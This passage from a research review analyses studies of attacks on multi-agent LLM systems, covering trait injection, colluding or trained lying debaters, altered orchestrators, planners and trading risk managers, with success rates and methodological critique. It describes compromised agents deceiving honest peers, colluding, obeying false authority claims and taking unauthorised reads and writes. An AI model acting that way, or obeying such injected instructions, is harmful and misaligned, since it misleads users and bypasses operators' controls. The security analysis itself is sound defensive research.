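The published averages for both scores do not show how the judge treated agents that refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, had a final role score of 60.4 even though only 28.2% of its agents produced harmful output. If refusals had scored zero and counted towards the average, the score could not have exceeded 28.2. So either the judge gave some credit to agents that produced no harmful output, or the average left them out.

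The cooperation score is also high in round one, reaching 97.2 in one experiment. Only one agent has written anything at that point, so the score can reflect only what that agent writes about working with its colleagues.

### Eight models from 2025 or earlier

The table gives the results for the full attack. All eight models are now out of date, so the rates describe how models behaved in 2025 rather than how current systems behave.

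| Model | Success, round 1 | Success, round 3 | Success, round 8 | Role consistency, round 8 | Harmful cooperation, round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.8% | 93.8% | 99.9% | 97.4 | 93.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 20.0% | 93.2% | 97.6% | 94.9 | 74.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.8% | 82.6% | 91.2% | 92.3 | 60.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 15.0% | 64.0% | 79.0% | 87.4 | 68.5 |
| GPT-4o | 19.7% | 74.8% | 77.1% | 78.2 | 64.3 |
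| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.3% | 47.1% | 44.5% | 68.6 | 47.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.1% | 33.1% | 36.6% | 64.3 | 81.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 26.0% | 28.2% | 60.4 | 55.2 |

Rates varied widely by model, from 28.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 99.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Size alone does not explain the differences, since Llama 3 and Llama 3.3 both have 70 billion parameters, but Llama 3.3's final rate was less than half of Llama 3's. Zhu and colleagues suggest that Gemini was vulnerable because it follows instructions well, though they did not test this explanation.

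Most of the increase came by round three, partly because more agents became active as messages spread, so more could produce harmful output. The steep rise between rounds one and three is therefore weak evidence that agents were weakening one another's resistance.

Only the starting agent is active in the first round, so multiplying that round's rate by five gives the share of runs in which it produced harmful output. This comes to 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about 41% for Llama 3.3 and 100% for Qwen2.5. All three figures are close to the final rates, as expected if groups usually followed their first agent. With DeepSeek-V3, the starting agent produced harmful output in about 77% of runs, but the final rate was only 44.5%, so many of the later agents must have resisted or the earlier ones stopped. Results for individual runs would show which, but Zhu and colleagues report only averages.

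The three measures also did not always rank the models in the same order. Llama 3.3 had the second-lowest success rate but the second-highest cooperation score. Zhu and colleagues credit it with the best safety performance among the open models, which is fair for success rate and role consistency but not for cooperation.

### What did knowledge of the group add?

*MASTER* claims that an attacker can do more damage by using information about agents' roles and the links between them. Zhu and colleagues tested this by removing each kind of information in turn, and by trying a generic jailbreak that used neither.

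| Attack | Success, round 3 | Success, round 8 | Role consistency, round 8 | Harmful cooperation, round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With role and layout information | 91.9% | 96.4% | 94.9 | 87.2 |
| Without role information | 94.0% | 99.5% | 82.3 | 80.7 |
| Without layout information | 92.3% | 96.4% | 95.0 | 41.0 |
| Generic jailbreak | 82.4% | 92.2% | 89.3 | 51.2 |

Zhu and colleagues claim that this information significantly increases success, role consistency and cooperation, but the evidence for increased success is weak. The attack succeeded slightly more often without role information, and exactly as often without layout information. Only the generic jailbreak did worse in the final round, by 4.2 percentage points. It was also slower, trailing the full attack by 9.5 points in round three.

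The information affected the kind of harm more than how often it occurred. Without role information, role consistency fell from 94.9 to 82.3, and without layout information, cooperation fell from 87.2 to 41.0. The agents were just as likely to produce something harmful, but they referred less to their own jobs or to one another's work.

Even this conclusion needs some care, because the generic jailbreak used neither role nor layout information, yet it got a higher role consistency score (89.3) than the attack that lacked only role information and a higher cooperation score (51.2) than the attack that lacked only layout information. Something else in the wording of the attacks must therefore affect both scores. The full attack beat the generic jailbreak by only 5.6 points in role consistency but by 36 in cooperation, so the evidence that layout information helps an attack is much stronger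 than the evidence that role information does.

Zhu and colleagues argue that higher role and cooperation scores mean worse harm, since an agent that stays in its role can exploit its expertise and permissions, and a team can divide the work. They also ran a user study comparing responses from the full attack with those from an attack without role and layout information, and they report that people's assessments supported the scores. The study supports the scores as descriptions of the text, but it doesn't show whether more cooperative answers would lead to more damage in practice.

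Another limitation is that the success rates were already close to 100%, which left little room for extra information to raise them. Zhu and colleagues do not name the model used in this comparison, and its figures match none of the eight models in the main results. A better test would use a model such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which most agents did not produce harmful output, so knowledge of roles and layout might make more difference.

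Operators may not be able to prevent this kind of attack by keeping the agents' roles and the group's layout secret. In this comparison, which used only one model, an attacker who knew nothing about the group succeeded almost as often as one who knew everything. Secrecy could still make the results of an attack less coordinated, and Zhu and colleagues include a detector for leaks of this information among the defences they tested.

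### Fields of work and the number of agents reached

Of the seven fields, data management systems had the highest success rate and education systems the lowest. Education systems also had the lowest scores for role consistency and cooperation. Zhu and colleagues conclude that data management is the most vulnerable field and education the most resilient.

However, this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the field. The attacker chose different traits for each field, so an attack on a school's system aimed at a different kind of harm from an attack on a database. Models may refuse to cause some of these harms more readily than others, whatever the system is for. Layout may also explain the differences, because a language model picked one to suit each system and chain layouts had the lowest average success rate. A fairer test would give the same team the same harmful aim in several fields.

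The sample was also uneven, with the most systems in data management and the fewest in healthcare and finance. The results for those two fields are therefore the least certain, although a successful attack there could be especially serious.

In a separate experiment, Zhu and colleagues varied how many of the five agents received the malicious traits at the start. The attack's success rose strongly with that number, and rose faster in the early rounds. Role consistency also increased, while cooperation declined slightly.

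Much of this follows from how Zhu and colleagues calculate success. If every agent with the traits misbehaved and no other agent did, the rate would be 20% with one agent reached, 60% with three and 100% with five, even without any influence between agents. They acknowledge that their definitions naturally push the averages up.

The cooperation score barely responded to the number of agents reached. The researchers suspect that corrupted agents draw the others into some harmful cooperation, so the average is already fairly high when the attacker has reached only one or two. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly. Separate scores for the agents that never received the traits would show whether harmful cooperation had spread to them.

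This experiment also does not closely match an attack by someone who can only talk to the agents. The researchers could decide exactly how many agents received the traits, which an ordinary user normally could not do.

### From harmful text to harmful actions

The agents in *MASTER* could not use real tools, so they could write a plan to steal data, for example, but not carry it out. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and call for tests on systems that can act on their environment. A real attack might fail because an agent lacked permission, made a technical mistake or got an error from a tool, but an agent with tools can also cause harm that a written answer cannot.

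Two studies from 2026 supply part of the missing evidence. Both include misuse tests in which the attacker is an ordinary user and the agents have working tools. In these tests, the user asked for something harmful without injecting traits, so the results show how well newer models resist misuse in a group, but not whether the attack in *MASTER* would still work.

In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag and colleagues tested agents with browser, desktop and coding tools. On browser tasks, GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful requests in any arrangement they tried, and Claude Sonnet 4 at most 7%. The weaker models complied far more often, with Qwen3-VL reaching 41% in one arrangement and Llama 70B reaching 45%.

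GPT-5.4 was less reliable on the desktop. It completed 11.4% of the harmful tasks when working alone and up to 15.9% in a group, a difference of only two tasks out of 44. But in every arrangement, it completed at most 1.2% of the requests for malicious code.

In *ORBIT*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) repeated the browser test with some newer models and found a similar gap between models. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed between 0% and 5% of 100 harmful tasks, depending on the layout. Qwen3-235B completed between 17% and 36%. With 100 tasks, a result of 0% is statistically compatible with a true rate of almost 4%, so the small differences between GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 mean little.

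The later study's LLM judge is also better documented. It agreed with a human grader on 91 of 100 sampled decisions, while Zhu and colleagues report no equivalent figure for their judge's decisions about harmful output. An error rate of around 9% could reverse the order of models only a few points apart, such as Llama 3 and GPT-4o, but it would not erase the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

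Results for GPT-4o allow a rough comparison between the old attack and the plain requests. In *MASTER*, 77.1% of GPT-4o agents produced harmful output by the last round. In Hagag and colleagues' browser tests, GPT-4o completed between 3% and 38% of the harmful tasks, depending on the arrangement. The browser figures may be lower because no traits were injected, but finishing a task with real tools is also harder than writing something harmful.

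The low rates for GPT-5.4 and the Claude models are encouraging, but they come from fixed requests. An attacker who adapts to the system, as in *MASTER*, might do better. Repeating *MASTER*'s three stages on current models with working tools would test this, and would also show whether the agents' corrupted traits affect their actions.

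## How far can a few agents with rewritten instructions sway the rest?

Unlike an ordinary user, an attacker who can rewrite system prompts can make some agents lie from the start. The damage then depends largely on how the honest agents, whose instructions have not changed, respond. Results vary widely. In one recent test, honest agents seldom adopted a lie from agents with rewritten prompts. In another, an agent specially trained to lie cut the accuracy of three small models from 69% to 25%. Groups also gave wrong answers even when none of the honest agents believed the lie.

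Most of these experiments use debate, in which several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own over one or more rounds. A vote or an orchestrator then decides the final answer. Developers use debate because agents can correct one another's mistakes, but it also lets a lying agent persuade the others to abandon a correct answer.

### One adversary among three debaters

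In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran an early test in which three agents debated for three rounds and settled the answer by majority vote. The questions covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and law. The attacker controlled one agent's instructions, gave it a wrong answer and had it try to persuade the other two. The group's accuracy was between 10 and almost 40 percentage points lower than in debates without an adversary.

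Part of that fall needs no persuasion, because the adversary also votes. Suppose each honest agent is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. Three honest agents then reach a correct majority with probability

$$3p^2 - 2p^3,$$

which is about 90% when $p$ is 0.8. If one of the three always votes for a wrong answer, both of the others have to be right, and the probability drops to $p^2$, or 64%. The group loses 26 points although neither honest agent has changed its mind. The loss would be smaller in practice if agents running on the same model tend to get the same questions wrong.

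Comparing the first and last votes within a debate shows the effect of persuasion more clearly, since the adversary takes part in both. GPT-3.5 groups lost between 20 and 30 points from the first vote to the last, and Llama 3 8B groups lost between 12 and 25. GPT-4o groups lost at most 6 points and gained almost 9 on the legal questions. Their agreement with the adversary fell during the debate on all four sets of questions, so the adversary gained little by arguing.

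Longer debates did not help the weaker models. When Amayuelas and colleagues extended some debates to as many as nine rounds, agents that had adopted the wrong answer did not switch back. Larger groups, of up to six agents, were more accurate overall, but their accuracy still fell from round to round by a similar proportion.

Seemingly minor details of the setup can also change the result. *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems* tested a team leader with a misleading adviser. Whether the leader accepted the wrong solution depended heavily on its system prompt, the task, the number and order of the agents, and even their names.

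### Sabotage in teams with different jobs

Unlike debaters, who all do the same job, the agents in *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) have specialised roles. This benchmark, which appeared at the ACL computational linguistics conference in 2026, has one team of four agents for each of five fields: education, law, finance, healthcare and news. The legal team, for example, has agents for research, case analysis, drafting and compliance. The agents use simulated tools, some of which stand in for harmful actions.

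The benchmark has 300 adversarial cases, 50 for each of six attacks. Three of the attacks rewrite agents' system prompts. A fourth, which the paper calls impersonation, doesn't change the agents but adds to the user's request a false claim that someone in authority wants the task done. The table gives the results for ten models in three arrangements of agents, all built with AutoGen. The averages weight the 30 combinations equally.

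| Attack | What the attacker changes | What counts as success | Range | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic agent | One agent's instructions | Misleading output or a failed task | 20–70% | 46% |
| Colluding agents | Two agents' instructions | Both carry out their part of a harmful plan | 0–34% | 7% |
| Contradicting agents | Two agents' instructions | Harmful output or a failed task | 4–32% | 16% |
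| False claim of authority | The user's request | An agent carries out the malicious request | 40–98% | 80% |

The paper's text gives a narrower range for collusion, 2% to 16%. That fits 27 of the 30 results, but two are 0% and one, for Llama-3.1-8B, is 34%. The 34% is doubtful because collusion succeeds only if both agents use their harmful tools, and in a separate count at least one of them did so in only 20% of the same cases. The LLM judge that helped score collusion may have applied a looser standard than the written one.

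Collusion has a stricter test for success than erratic behavior, so the averages don't show that one erratic agent is more dangerous than two colluding ones. At least one colluder used its harmful tool in 10% to 48% of cases, depending on the model and arrangement. An erratic agent counts as successful whenever the task fails, which often happened anyway. On harmless tasks with no attacker, the AutoGen teams correctly used an average of only 17% to 79% of the tools they needed. Some of the failures in the erratic and contradicting cases would probably have occurred without sabotage.

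The judge was also least reliable where agents contradicted one another. Measured against human labels on a sample of 140 logs, its F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses, was 75% for these cases, 80% for erratic agents and 90% for colluding ones.

In the collusion cases, the compromised agents do the harm themselves with their own tools, so the results show little about how they influence honest agents. Kavathekar and colleagues also tested an agent that could act only by persuading the others. It failed in every field, with every model and in every arrangement, and they left it out of the main results. They suspect that current agents are fairly resistant to persuasion alone.

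The researchers argue that false authority claims succeed because agents give priority to people who seem to be in charge. But prompt injections in the user's request succeeded in 76% of cases on average, close to the 80% for authority claims, so the agents may have followed almost any instruction placed there, whoever it claimed to come from. All ten models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may resist these attacks better.

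### Three liars out of five

In *MADBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured directly whether honest agents change their minds. Five agents each proposed an answer, read the others' proposals and revised their own once. An orchestrator then read the final reports and decided. The attacker replaced the system prompts of one, two or three of the five agents but did not alter the orchestrator in these tests.

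The compromised agents lied in one of three ways. Colluding agents all supported the same wrong answer, while independent agents each picked its own. Inconsistent agents gave different answers and evidence to different colleagues. If the library's agents were debating when the building reopens, three colluders might all say 2 January, while an inconsistent agent might give each colleague a different date.

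The table gives the results on 100 questions, with every agent running on GPT-4o. An unauthorised action is any attempt to read or write something that the task does not allow. The last column covers only honest agents that began with the correct answer.

| Compromised agents | Correct answers turned wrong | Runs with an unauthorised action | Honest agents that switched to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
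| 1, colluding instructions | 14.81% | 58% | 2.14% |
| 2, colluding | 16.98% | 60% | 0.75% |
| 3, colluding | 28.30% | 49% | 3.26% |
| 1, independent | 7.55% | 53% | 1.60% |
| 2, independent | 11.32% | 59% | 1.42% |
| 3, independent | 11.32% | 52% | 0.00% |
| 3, inconsistent | 5.66% | 74% | 1.06% |

Liu and colleagues calculate the rates of wrong answers using only the questions that the group answered correctly when there was no attack. The percentages imply that this was about 53 of the 100 questions, since 28.30% for three colluders matches 15 out of 53 and 5.66% for inconsistent agents matches three. One question changes the rate by nearly two points, so the smaller differences between rows could easily be chance, but the gap between colluding and inconsistent agents is substantial.

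Three colluding agents out of five would win every majority vote. The orchestrator sided with them on only 28.30% of the questions, so it must usually have weighed the evidence instead of following the majority. Adding more rounds of debate made little difference: the rate was 26.92% with two rounds and 33.33% with three.

### How a group can fail when nobody is convinced

At most 3.26% of the honest agents that began with the right answer switched to a wrong one, yet three colluders changed more than a quarter of the final answers. In one published transcript, for example, the agents had to name the film at the top of a list of worldwide box-office earnings. The correct answer was *Avatar*, but three colluding agents named *Avengers: Endgame*.

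Both honest agents first answered *Avatar*. After reading the other reports, they searched their documents again and called the evidence inconclusive or ambiguous. They did not accept *Endgame*, but they no longer gave a clear answer. The orchestrator received three confident reports for *Endgame* and two uncertain ones, and chose *Endgame* because most of the agents agreed on it.

The liars won here because they made the honest agents doubtful and the orchestrator followed the remaining majority. Liu and colleagues do not report how often honest agents became uncertain, so we can't tell whether this transcript is typical. Still, a low rate of switching answers is poor evidence that a group is safe. An operator would also need to know how many honest agents stopped defending the right answer and how the orchestrator treats reports that express doubt.

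On the same question, three agents that lied independently failed to change the final answer. All three ended up naming *Titanic*, but the honest agents kept *Avatar* and cited earnings figures for it. The orchestrator overruled the majority because the evidence for *Avatar* was better.

### Fewer wrong answers but more unauthorised actions

Inconsistent lies produced the fewest wrong answers (5.66%) but the most runs with unauthorised actions (74%). Wrong answers were probably rare because votes scattered over several of them gave the orchestrator no reason to prefer any one. Liu and colleagues suggest that scattered proposals also create more opportunities for unauthorised actions.

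Their transcripts give this second explanation only weak support. When the compromised agents were inconsistent, the orchestrator correctly answered *Avatar* but also saved its answer and reasoning to a new file. The task asked only for an answer, so creating the file counted as an unauthorised write. The orchestrator did much the same when the compromised agents lied independently. An unrequested file is far less serious than a stolen document or a payment, though the benchmark counts them all alike. The three kinds of attack also differed in their prompts, report formats and message delivery, and Liu and colleagues warn that the transcripts cannot isolate the effect of coordination.

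The results are more worrying when the attacker wants an action instead of a wrong answer. With three compromised agents, an unauthorised action occurred in every run when they pursued a forbidden read and in 96% of runs when they pursued a forbidden write. The reads are unsurprising, because a compromised debater could make one itself. But only the orchestrator could write, so the compromised agents apparently got an orchestrator with unaltered instructions to act for them. Some of those writes may again be files that it would have saved anyway.

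### Do newer models resist better?

Liu and colleagues repeated the attack by three colluders with two newer OpenAI models.

| Model | Correct answers turned wrong | Runs with an unauthorised action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.30% | 49% |
| GPT-5 | 6.90% | 12% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.28% | 7% |

The improvement since GPT-4o is too large to be chance, but the difference in wrong answers between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra could be. Their rates are consistent with four wrong answers out of 58 for GPT-5 and two out of 61 for GPT-6 Astra. Some answers also change between runs for reasons unrelated to the lie. On GPT-4o, attacks aimed at something other than the answer still turned 1.89% to 3.77% of correct answers wrong. GPT-6 Astra's rate is within that range, so the colluders may have had almost no effect on its answers.

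It is less clear which agents account for this result, because the orchestrator, the honest agents and the liars all ran on the same model within each test. GPT-6 Astra may be better at recognising lies, but it may also be less willing to lie or less persuasive when it does. Pairing GPT-6 Astra's honest agents with liars running on another model would separate these explanations.

### A liar trained for the job

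An attacker who can supply a new model, not just new instructions, can do much more damage. Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion from Within*, placed one malicious agent in a debate with three honest ones, all running on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. Without an attack, the honest agents answered 68.9% of difficult multiple-choice questions correctly. Their accuracy fell to 61.0% when the malicious agent had no special training, and to 25.4% when it had been trained to mislead such groups.

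These figures exclude the malicious agent's own answers, so its votes cannot explain the fall. Superior knowledge cannot explain it either, because the malicious agent's model had only about 4 billion parameters, fewer than half as many as each honest agent's. A language model monitoring the debates identified the malicious agent only 13.0% of the time, yet it accused an agent in 20.5% of debates that had no malicious agent.

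Ju and colleagues' experiment differs from *MADBench* in several ways that favour the trained liar, which may explain why these results seem to contradict the switching rate of 3.26% in *MADBench*. Its honest agents ran on a smaller model and had no documents to check, and the debates lasted longer. One of the three had a system prompt that made it open to suggestion. The attacker also knew the honest agents' instructions and had records of their earlier conversations. Someone who can only edit a role file could not reproduce the attack, but an organisation that lets outsiders' agents join its debates might face an opponent with some of these advantages.

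Without training, better arguments may matter less. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) gave a malicious agent four levels of argument, from a bare wrong answer to an elaborate false derivation, in debates on GPT-4.1. Honest agents abandoned correct answers on between 5.4% and 10.0% of questions, and the rate did not rise steadily as the arguments got stronger. Each level covered only 100 mathematics problems, where a capable model can check a derivation itself. A subtler lie could work better on a question whose answer can't be checked.

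### Preventing a decision

An attacker may be satisfied if the group never decides. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked groups of agents to agree on a number between 0 and 50. No agent had a reason to prefer any particular number, and a decision was valid only if an honest agent had started with that number. The game lasted up to 50 rounds and ended early if two-thirds of all the agents voted to stop.

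In experiments by Berdoz and colleagues, only 41.6% of 600 runs without an attacker ended in valid agreement. With Qwen3-14B, the larger of the two models, the rate was 67.4%. They then added one to four malicious agents to eight honest ones running on that model. Agreement became rarer. Nearly all the failed runs reached the time limit, and the groups seldom settled on an invalid number.

This is weak evidence that honest agents resist being steered, because the malicious agents had instructions to prevent agreement, not to promote a particular number. The voting rule also made it easier for them to block agreement. In a group of twelve with four malicious members, a two-thirds vote needs eight agents, so all eight honest agents must vote to stop if the malicious ones refuse.

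Ju and colleagues found a similar effect in an agreement game where three honest agents tried to meet at one position on a line. The agents succeeded in 46% of games without an attacker and in 14% with the trained attacker. An attacker that moved to random positions reduced the rate to 30%, so about half of the drop required no skill. If the library's agents had to agree on the opening hours before publishing, one compromised agent could similarly delay the page without persuading any other agent of a wrong date.

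### Debates between different models

Developers sometimes mix models in a debate, hoping that different models will make different mistakes. Nilayam and colleagues studied what happens when an attacker controls one agent's instructions and gives it a plausible wrong answer to defend. They ran five-round debates among three agents. Two agents always used the same model, and only the attacker's agent changed models.

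The main measure, taken after the first exchange of messages, is the harmful-revision rate, the share of honest agents' answer changes that end in a wrong answer. The table's accuracy figures are for the honest agents at the end of the debate, excluding any newcomer running on a different model.

| Honest agents and task | Third agent | Agents changing their answer | Harmful-revision rate | Final accuracy |
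|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, hard mathematics | Same model, honest | 12.3% | 89.1% | 41.8% |
| | Different model, honest | 42.2% | 35.2% | 71.1% |
| | Different model, malicious | 44.2% | 90.0% | 21.8% |
| GPT-4.1, hard mathematics | Same model, honest | 17.9% | 73.6% | 74.8% |
| | Different model, honest | 20.6% | 58.8% | 81.4% |
| | Different model, malicious | 18.4% | 75.7% | 74.5% |
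| Llama 1B, school arithmetic | Same model, honest | 38.1% | 84.0% | 40.1% |
| | Different model, honest | 42.9% | 74.9% | 43.7% |
| | Different model, malicious | 48.6% | 86.8% | 33.2% |

An honest newcomer helped in all three settings. The gain was largest for Llama-3.1-70B, whose accuracy rose from 41.8% to 71.1%. The newcomer in that case was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that was probably much better at the problems, so the gain may have come from adding a stronger model rather than from diversity itself.

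The harmful-revision rate, which is the share of answer changes that are harmful, can understate the damage from a malicious newcomer. For Llama-3.1-70B, the rate barely differs between the group with no newcomer (89.1%) and the group with a malicious one (90.0%). But agents changed their answers more than three times as often in the group with the malicious newcomer. Harmful changes rose from 11.0% to 39.8% of opportunities to revise, and final accuracy fell by half.

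GPT-4.1 was much harder to mislead. Its accuracy with a malicious newcomer was almost the same as without one, so choosing a bad partner mainly meant missing the 6.6 points that an honest one would have added. In a related test, the malicious agent also ran on GPT-4.1, and the honest agents finished with exactly as many correct answers as without it. The totals matched partly by coincidence, since in 78 cases an honest agent was right only when the malicious agent was absent, and in another 78 only when it was present. The malicious agent blocked some corrections, but it also discouraged some honest agents from revising answers that were already correct.

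An operator who cannot be sure of a newcomer's intentions has to weigh the possible gain against the possible loss. If an honest newcomer adds $g$ points and a malicious one removes $l$, adding it improves the expected result as long as the probability that it is malicious is below

$$q^* = \frac{g}{g + l}.$$

Nilayam and colleagues calculate this threshold from the harmful-revision rate and get 98% for Llama-3.1-70B, 88% for GPT-4.1 and 77% for the smallest models. These values make mixing models look safe even when a newcomer is probably malicious. Thresholds based on final accuracy are about 59%, 96% and 34%, in the same order, so for the smallest models a newcomer with an even chance of being malicious would do more harm than good. The formula treats losing a correct answer as no worse than missing an improvement, and an operator who considers it worse should set the threshold lower.

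Using a different model for one of the honest agents may also protect a group that contains a malicious one. Nilayam and colleagues looked at questions that every honest agent answered correctly at first, and counted how often at least one honest agent was wrong by the end. With three Llama-3.1-70B agents, this happened on 13.6% of such questions when all three were honest and on 30.8% when one was malicious. Replacing one of the two honest Llama agents in the latter group with an honest gpt-oss-120b cut the rate to 6.1%. On science problems with GPT-4.1, the same replacement cut it from 7.3% to 2.6%.

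Unlike in the table, the newcomer's own answers count towards the result here. The 30.8% figure covers two Llama agents, while the 6.1% figure covers one Llama agent and one gpt-oss-120b agent, which may be harder to mislead. The group lost fewer correct answers, but the remaining Llama agent may have been no more resistant to the liar than before.

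## Does it matter which role is altered?

Attackers have changed the most outcomes when they altered the agent that makes the final decision. That agent often has other advantages, such as more powerful tools or the authority to give orders, so the experiments rarely show which of these matters most.

An altered role can be dangerous because of its tools, because other agents trust it, or because it controls the final decision. In the library team, the coder can write files, so an attacker who alters it can damage the website directly. The planner can't write files, but the coder normally follows its plan. The orchestrator returns the finished page, so it can replace everyone else's work with its own.

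Job titles may add to an agent's influence. *Belief in Authority* (2026) points out that researchers often give agents titles such as supervisor or chief technology officer without considering how those titles might bias the agents they interact with.

### An orchestrator under the attacker's control

In *MADBench*, Liu and colleagues also tested an attacker who added malicious instructions to the orchestrator's system prompt. When every agent ran on GPT-4o, this attacker changed 100% of correct answers to wrong ones, compared with 28.30% for three colluding debaters. The attack on the orchestrator also caused an unauthorised action in every run.

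To give a wrong answer, the orchestrator ignored the debaters' final reports and returned the answer the attacker had chosen. It did not need to persuade any of the five debaters, so the result would have been the same if they had all agreed on the right answer. It made the unauthorised writes with its own tools. Liu and colleagues describe the attack as a "direct-control baseline" for attacks that have to work through other agents. The 100% reflects GPT-4o's obedience to its altered system prompt, and we learn little from it about how well a group resists lies.

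Unauthorised reads instead relied on the debaters obeying the orchestrator, the agent that assigns their work. It told them to open a forbidden file as part of their assignment. An attacker who wanted to waste money could use the same authority to assign pointless calculations, and the median run under attack used 81% more tokens (the units of text for which model providers charge).

Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra only against colluding debaters, so it is unclear whether newer models would refuse such instructions when acting as the orchestrator.

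A milder change to the final decision-maker may have much less effect. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested a moderator that chose between two repairs for a faulty phone after hearing from ten other agents. Its system prompt gave it an initial preference but did not order it to choose that option. When seven of the ten agents disagreed with that preference, the moderator sided with them in three of four runs in one version of the experiment and in all four runs of another. The sample is small, but the contrast with *MADBench* suggests that the wording of the change matters as well as the role.

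### Four roles in a trading team

Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, attacked the roles in a simulated trading team one at a time. Analysts summarised news, social media and market data, two researchers argued for and against buying, a trader proposed a decision, and a risk manager made the final decision. The team ran mainly on GPT-4.1 and decided each day whether to buy, sell or hold Bitcoin and shares in Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla, using data from the first three months of 2026.

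An attack succeeded if it changed the day's decision to the one the attacker wanted. Days when the team would have made that decision anyway did not count. The last column gives the average change in the final value of a $100,000 portfolio when an attack affects a single day's decision.

| Role attacked | What the attacker changed | Success, target "sell" | Success, target "buy" | Average effect per attempt |
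|---|---|---|---|---|
| News analyst | 10% of the news articles it read | 21.8% | 19.1% | +$4 |
| Social media analyst | 10% of the posts it read | 29.8% | 24.0% | −$30 |
| Researcher | One researcher's instructions | 41.9% | 53.3% | −$60 |
| Trader | The trader's system prompt | 18.0% | 13.8% | +$40 |
| Risk manager | Text added to its input | 95.5% | 98.9% | −$43 |

The attack on the risk manager changed by far the most decisions, but the attack on a researcher lost slightly more money on average. Many changed decisions had no financial effect, such as an order to sell when the portfolio held no shares, and the median successful attack on the risk manager cost $0. The attack on the trader made money on average because of a few large gains, although the median successful attack lost $85. All these averages are below 0.1% of the portfolio and depend on how five prices moved in one quarter,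 so they can't show which role would lose the most money if altered.

Na and colleagues warn against reading the success rates as a ranking of roles, because each role faced a different attack. The attacks on analysts required only the ability to publish online, while the others required access to an agent inside the system. The risk manager also received a direct order to suspend its controls and make a particular decision. An equally direct order might have worked on the trader, whose altered prompt instead made it reverse the decision the evidence supported.

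An attacker who fed the analysts more fabricated news was still much less effective than one who controlled the risk manager. When Na and colleagues raised the share of fabricated news from 10% to 80%, the success rate for "buy" rose only from 19.1% to 30.6%. This supports the idea that the final decision matters, though the two attackers also differed in what they could change.

Altering the trader had the least effect on decisions, even though the trader comes immediately before the risk manager. Na and colleagues suggest that the unaltered risk manager may have rejected many of the trader's bad proposals. Removing the risk manager, or letting the trader make the final decision, would test this. None of the agents placed real trades, so the differences between roles are weak evidence of how dangerous trading tools are.

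### Planners and executors

Comparing planners with executors is a better test of whether tools matter, because a planner can direct the work without being able to carry it out. *PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) built two-agent systems for banking, travel, workplace messaging and office tasks. The planner could look at the user's data but not change it, while the executor had the tools to make payments, send messages and edit calendars.

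The attacker added a harmful goal to one agent's system prompt while a user asked for something harmless. A program then checked whether the harmful action had taken place or private information had leaked.

| Models | Attacker's goal | Success, planner altered | Success, executor altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini as planner, GPT-5 nano as executor | Harmful action | 84.4% | 70.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as both | Harmful action | 85.2% | 85.2% |
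| Gemini 2.5 Flash as both | Privacy leak | 76.8% | 63.2% |

Altering the planner was at least as effective as altering the executor in all three comparisons, even though the planner had no tools for acting on the user's data. An agent without such tools can therefore still be dangerous, because another agent will act for it. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), which catalogues threats but does not measure them, describes how agents that carry out a plan can treat its steps as already authorised and not check whether they are legitimate.

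Dong and colleagues conclude that attacks on the planner are particularly damaging, because its errors spread to every later step. For harmful actions, the evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. In the GPT system, the planner and executor ran on different models, so the gap of 13.5 percentage points between attacks on the two may reflect the models as well as the roles. In the Gemini system, where both agents ran on the same model, the gap disappeared for harmful actions but was 13.5 points for privacy leaks. Whether the planner matters more may therefore depend on the attacker's goal.

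Results were also mixed in a separate test where the attacker changed the agents' messages instead of their system prompts. Changing the planner's initial input worked best on both systems, with harmful actions in 82.0% of cases on GPT and 88.6% on Gemini. Changing the executor's report to the planner was more effective than changing the planner's instructions to the executor on GPT (76.1% versus 60.6%), but less effective on Gemini (77.9% versus 85.4%).

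Even with no agent altered, these systems had little resistance to harmful requests from users. The GPT system carried out 85.0% of them and the Gemini system 83.5%. Changing a system prompt still matters because it harms a user who asked for something innocent. The choice of role might matter more with models that refuse more often.

Attacks on planners succeeded, whereas in the trading results the last agent mattered most. One explanation for the difference is that an early role is more dangerous when later agents have to follow it than when they can overrule it. Dong and colleagues' executor takes orders from the planner, while Na and colleagues' risk manager can reject the trader's proposal.

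Hagag and colleagues varied how agents running on GPT-4o divided planning and execution, with a malicious user instead of an altered agent. The orchestrator either handed a complete plan to a single executor or reviewed the work after every action. The two arrangements completed similar shares of harmful tasks: 5% and 3% in the browser, 23.1% and 25.0% for code, and 4.5% and 2.3% on the desktop.

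Dividing the tools between two specialised executors had a much larger effect in the browser, where the agents completed 38% of the harmful tasks. For code, the rate was 25.6%, almost the same as with one executor. Hagag and colleagues changed the agents' tools and responsibilities together, so the browser result doesn't show which change made the system easier to misuse.

### Reviewers and auditors

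A reviewer that has no power to act may still be able to stop harmful work. Bowers, Khapre and Kalita (2025), in *Analyzing Code Injection Attacks on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Development*, measured how much protection a reviewer provides when agents work on 164 short programming problems. The attacker could change code after the coder had written it, and inserted a function meant to send a password file to an outside address.

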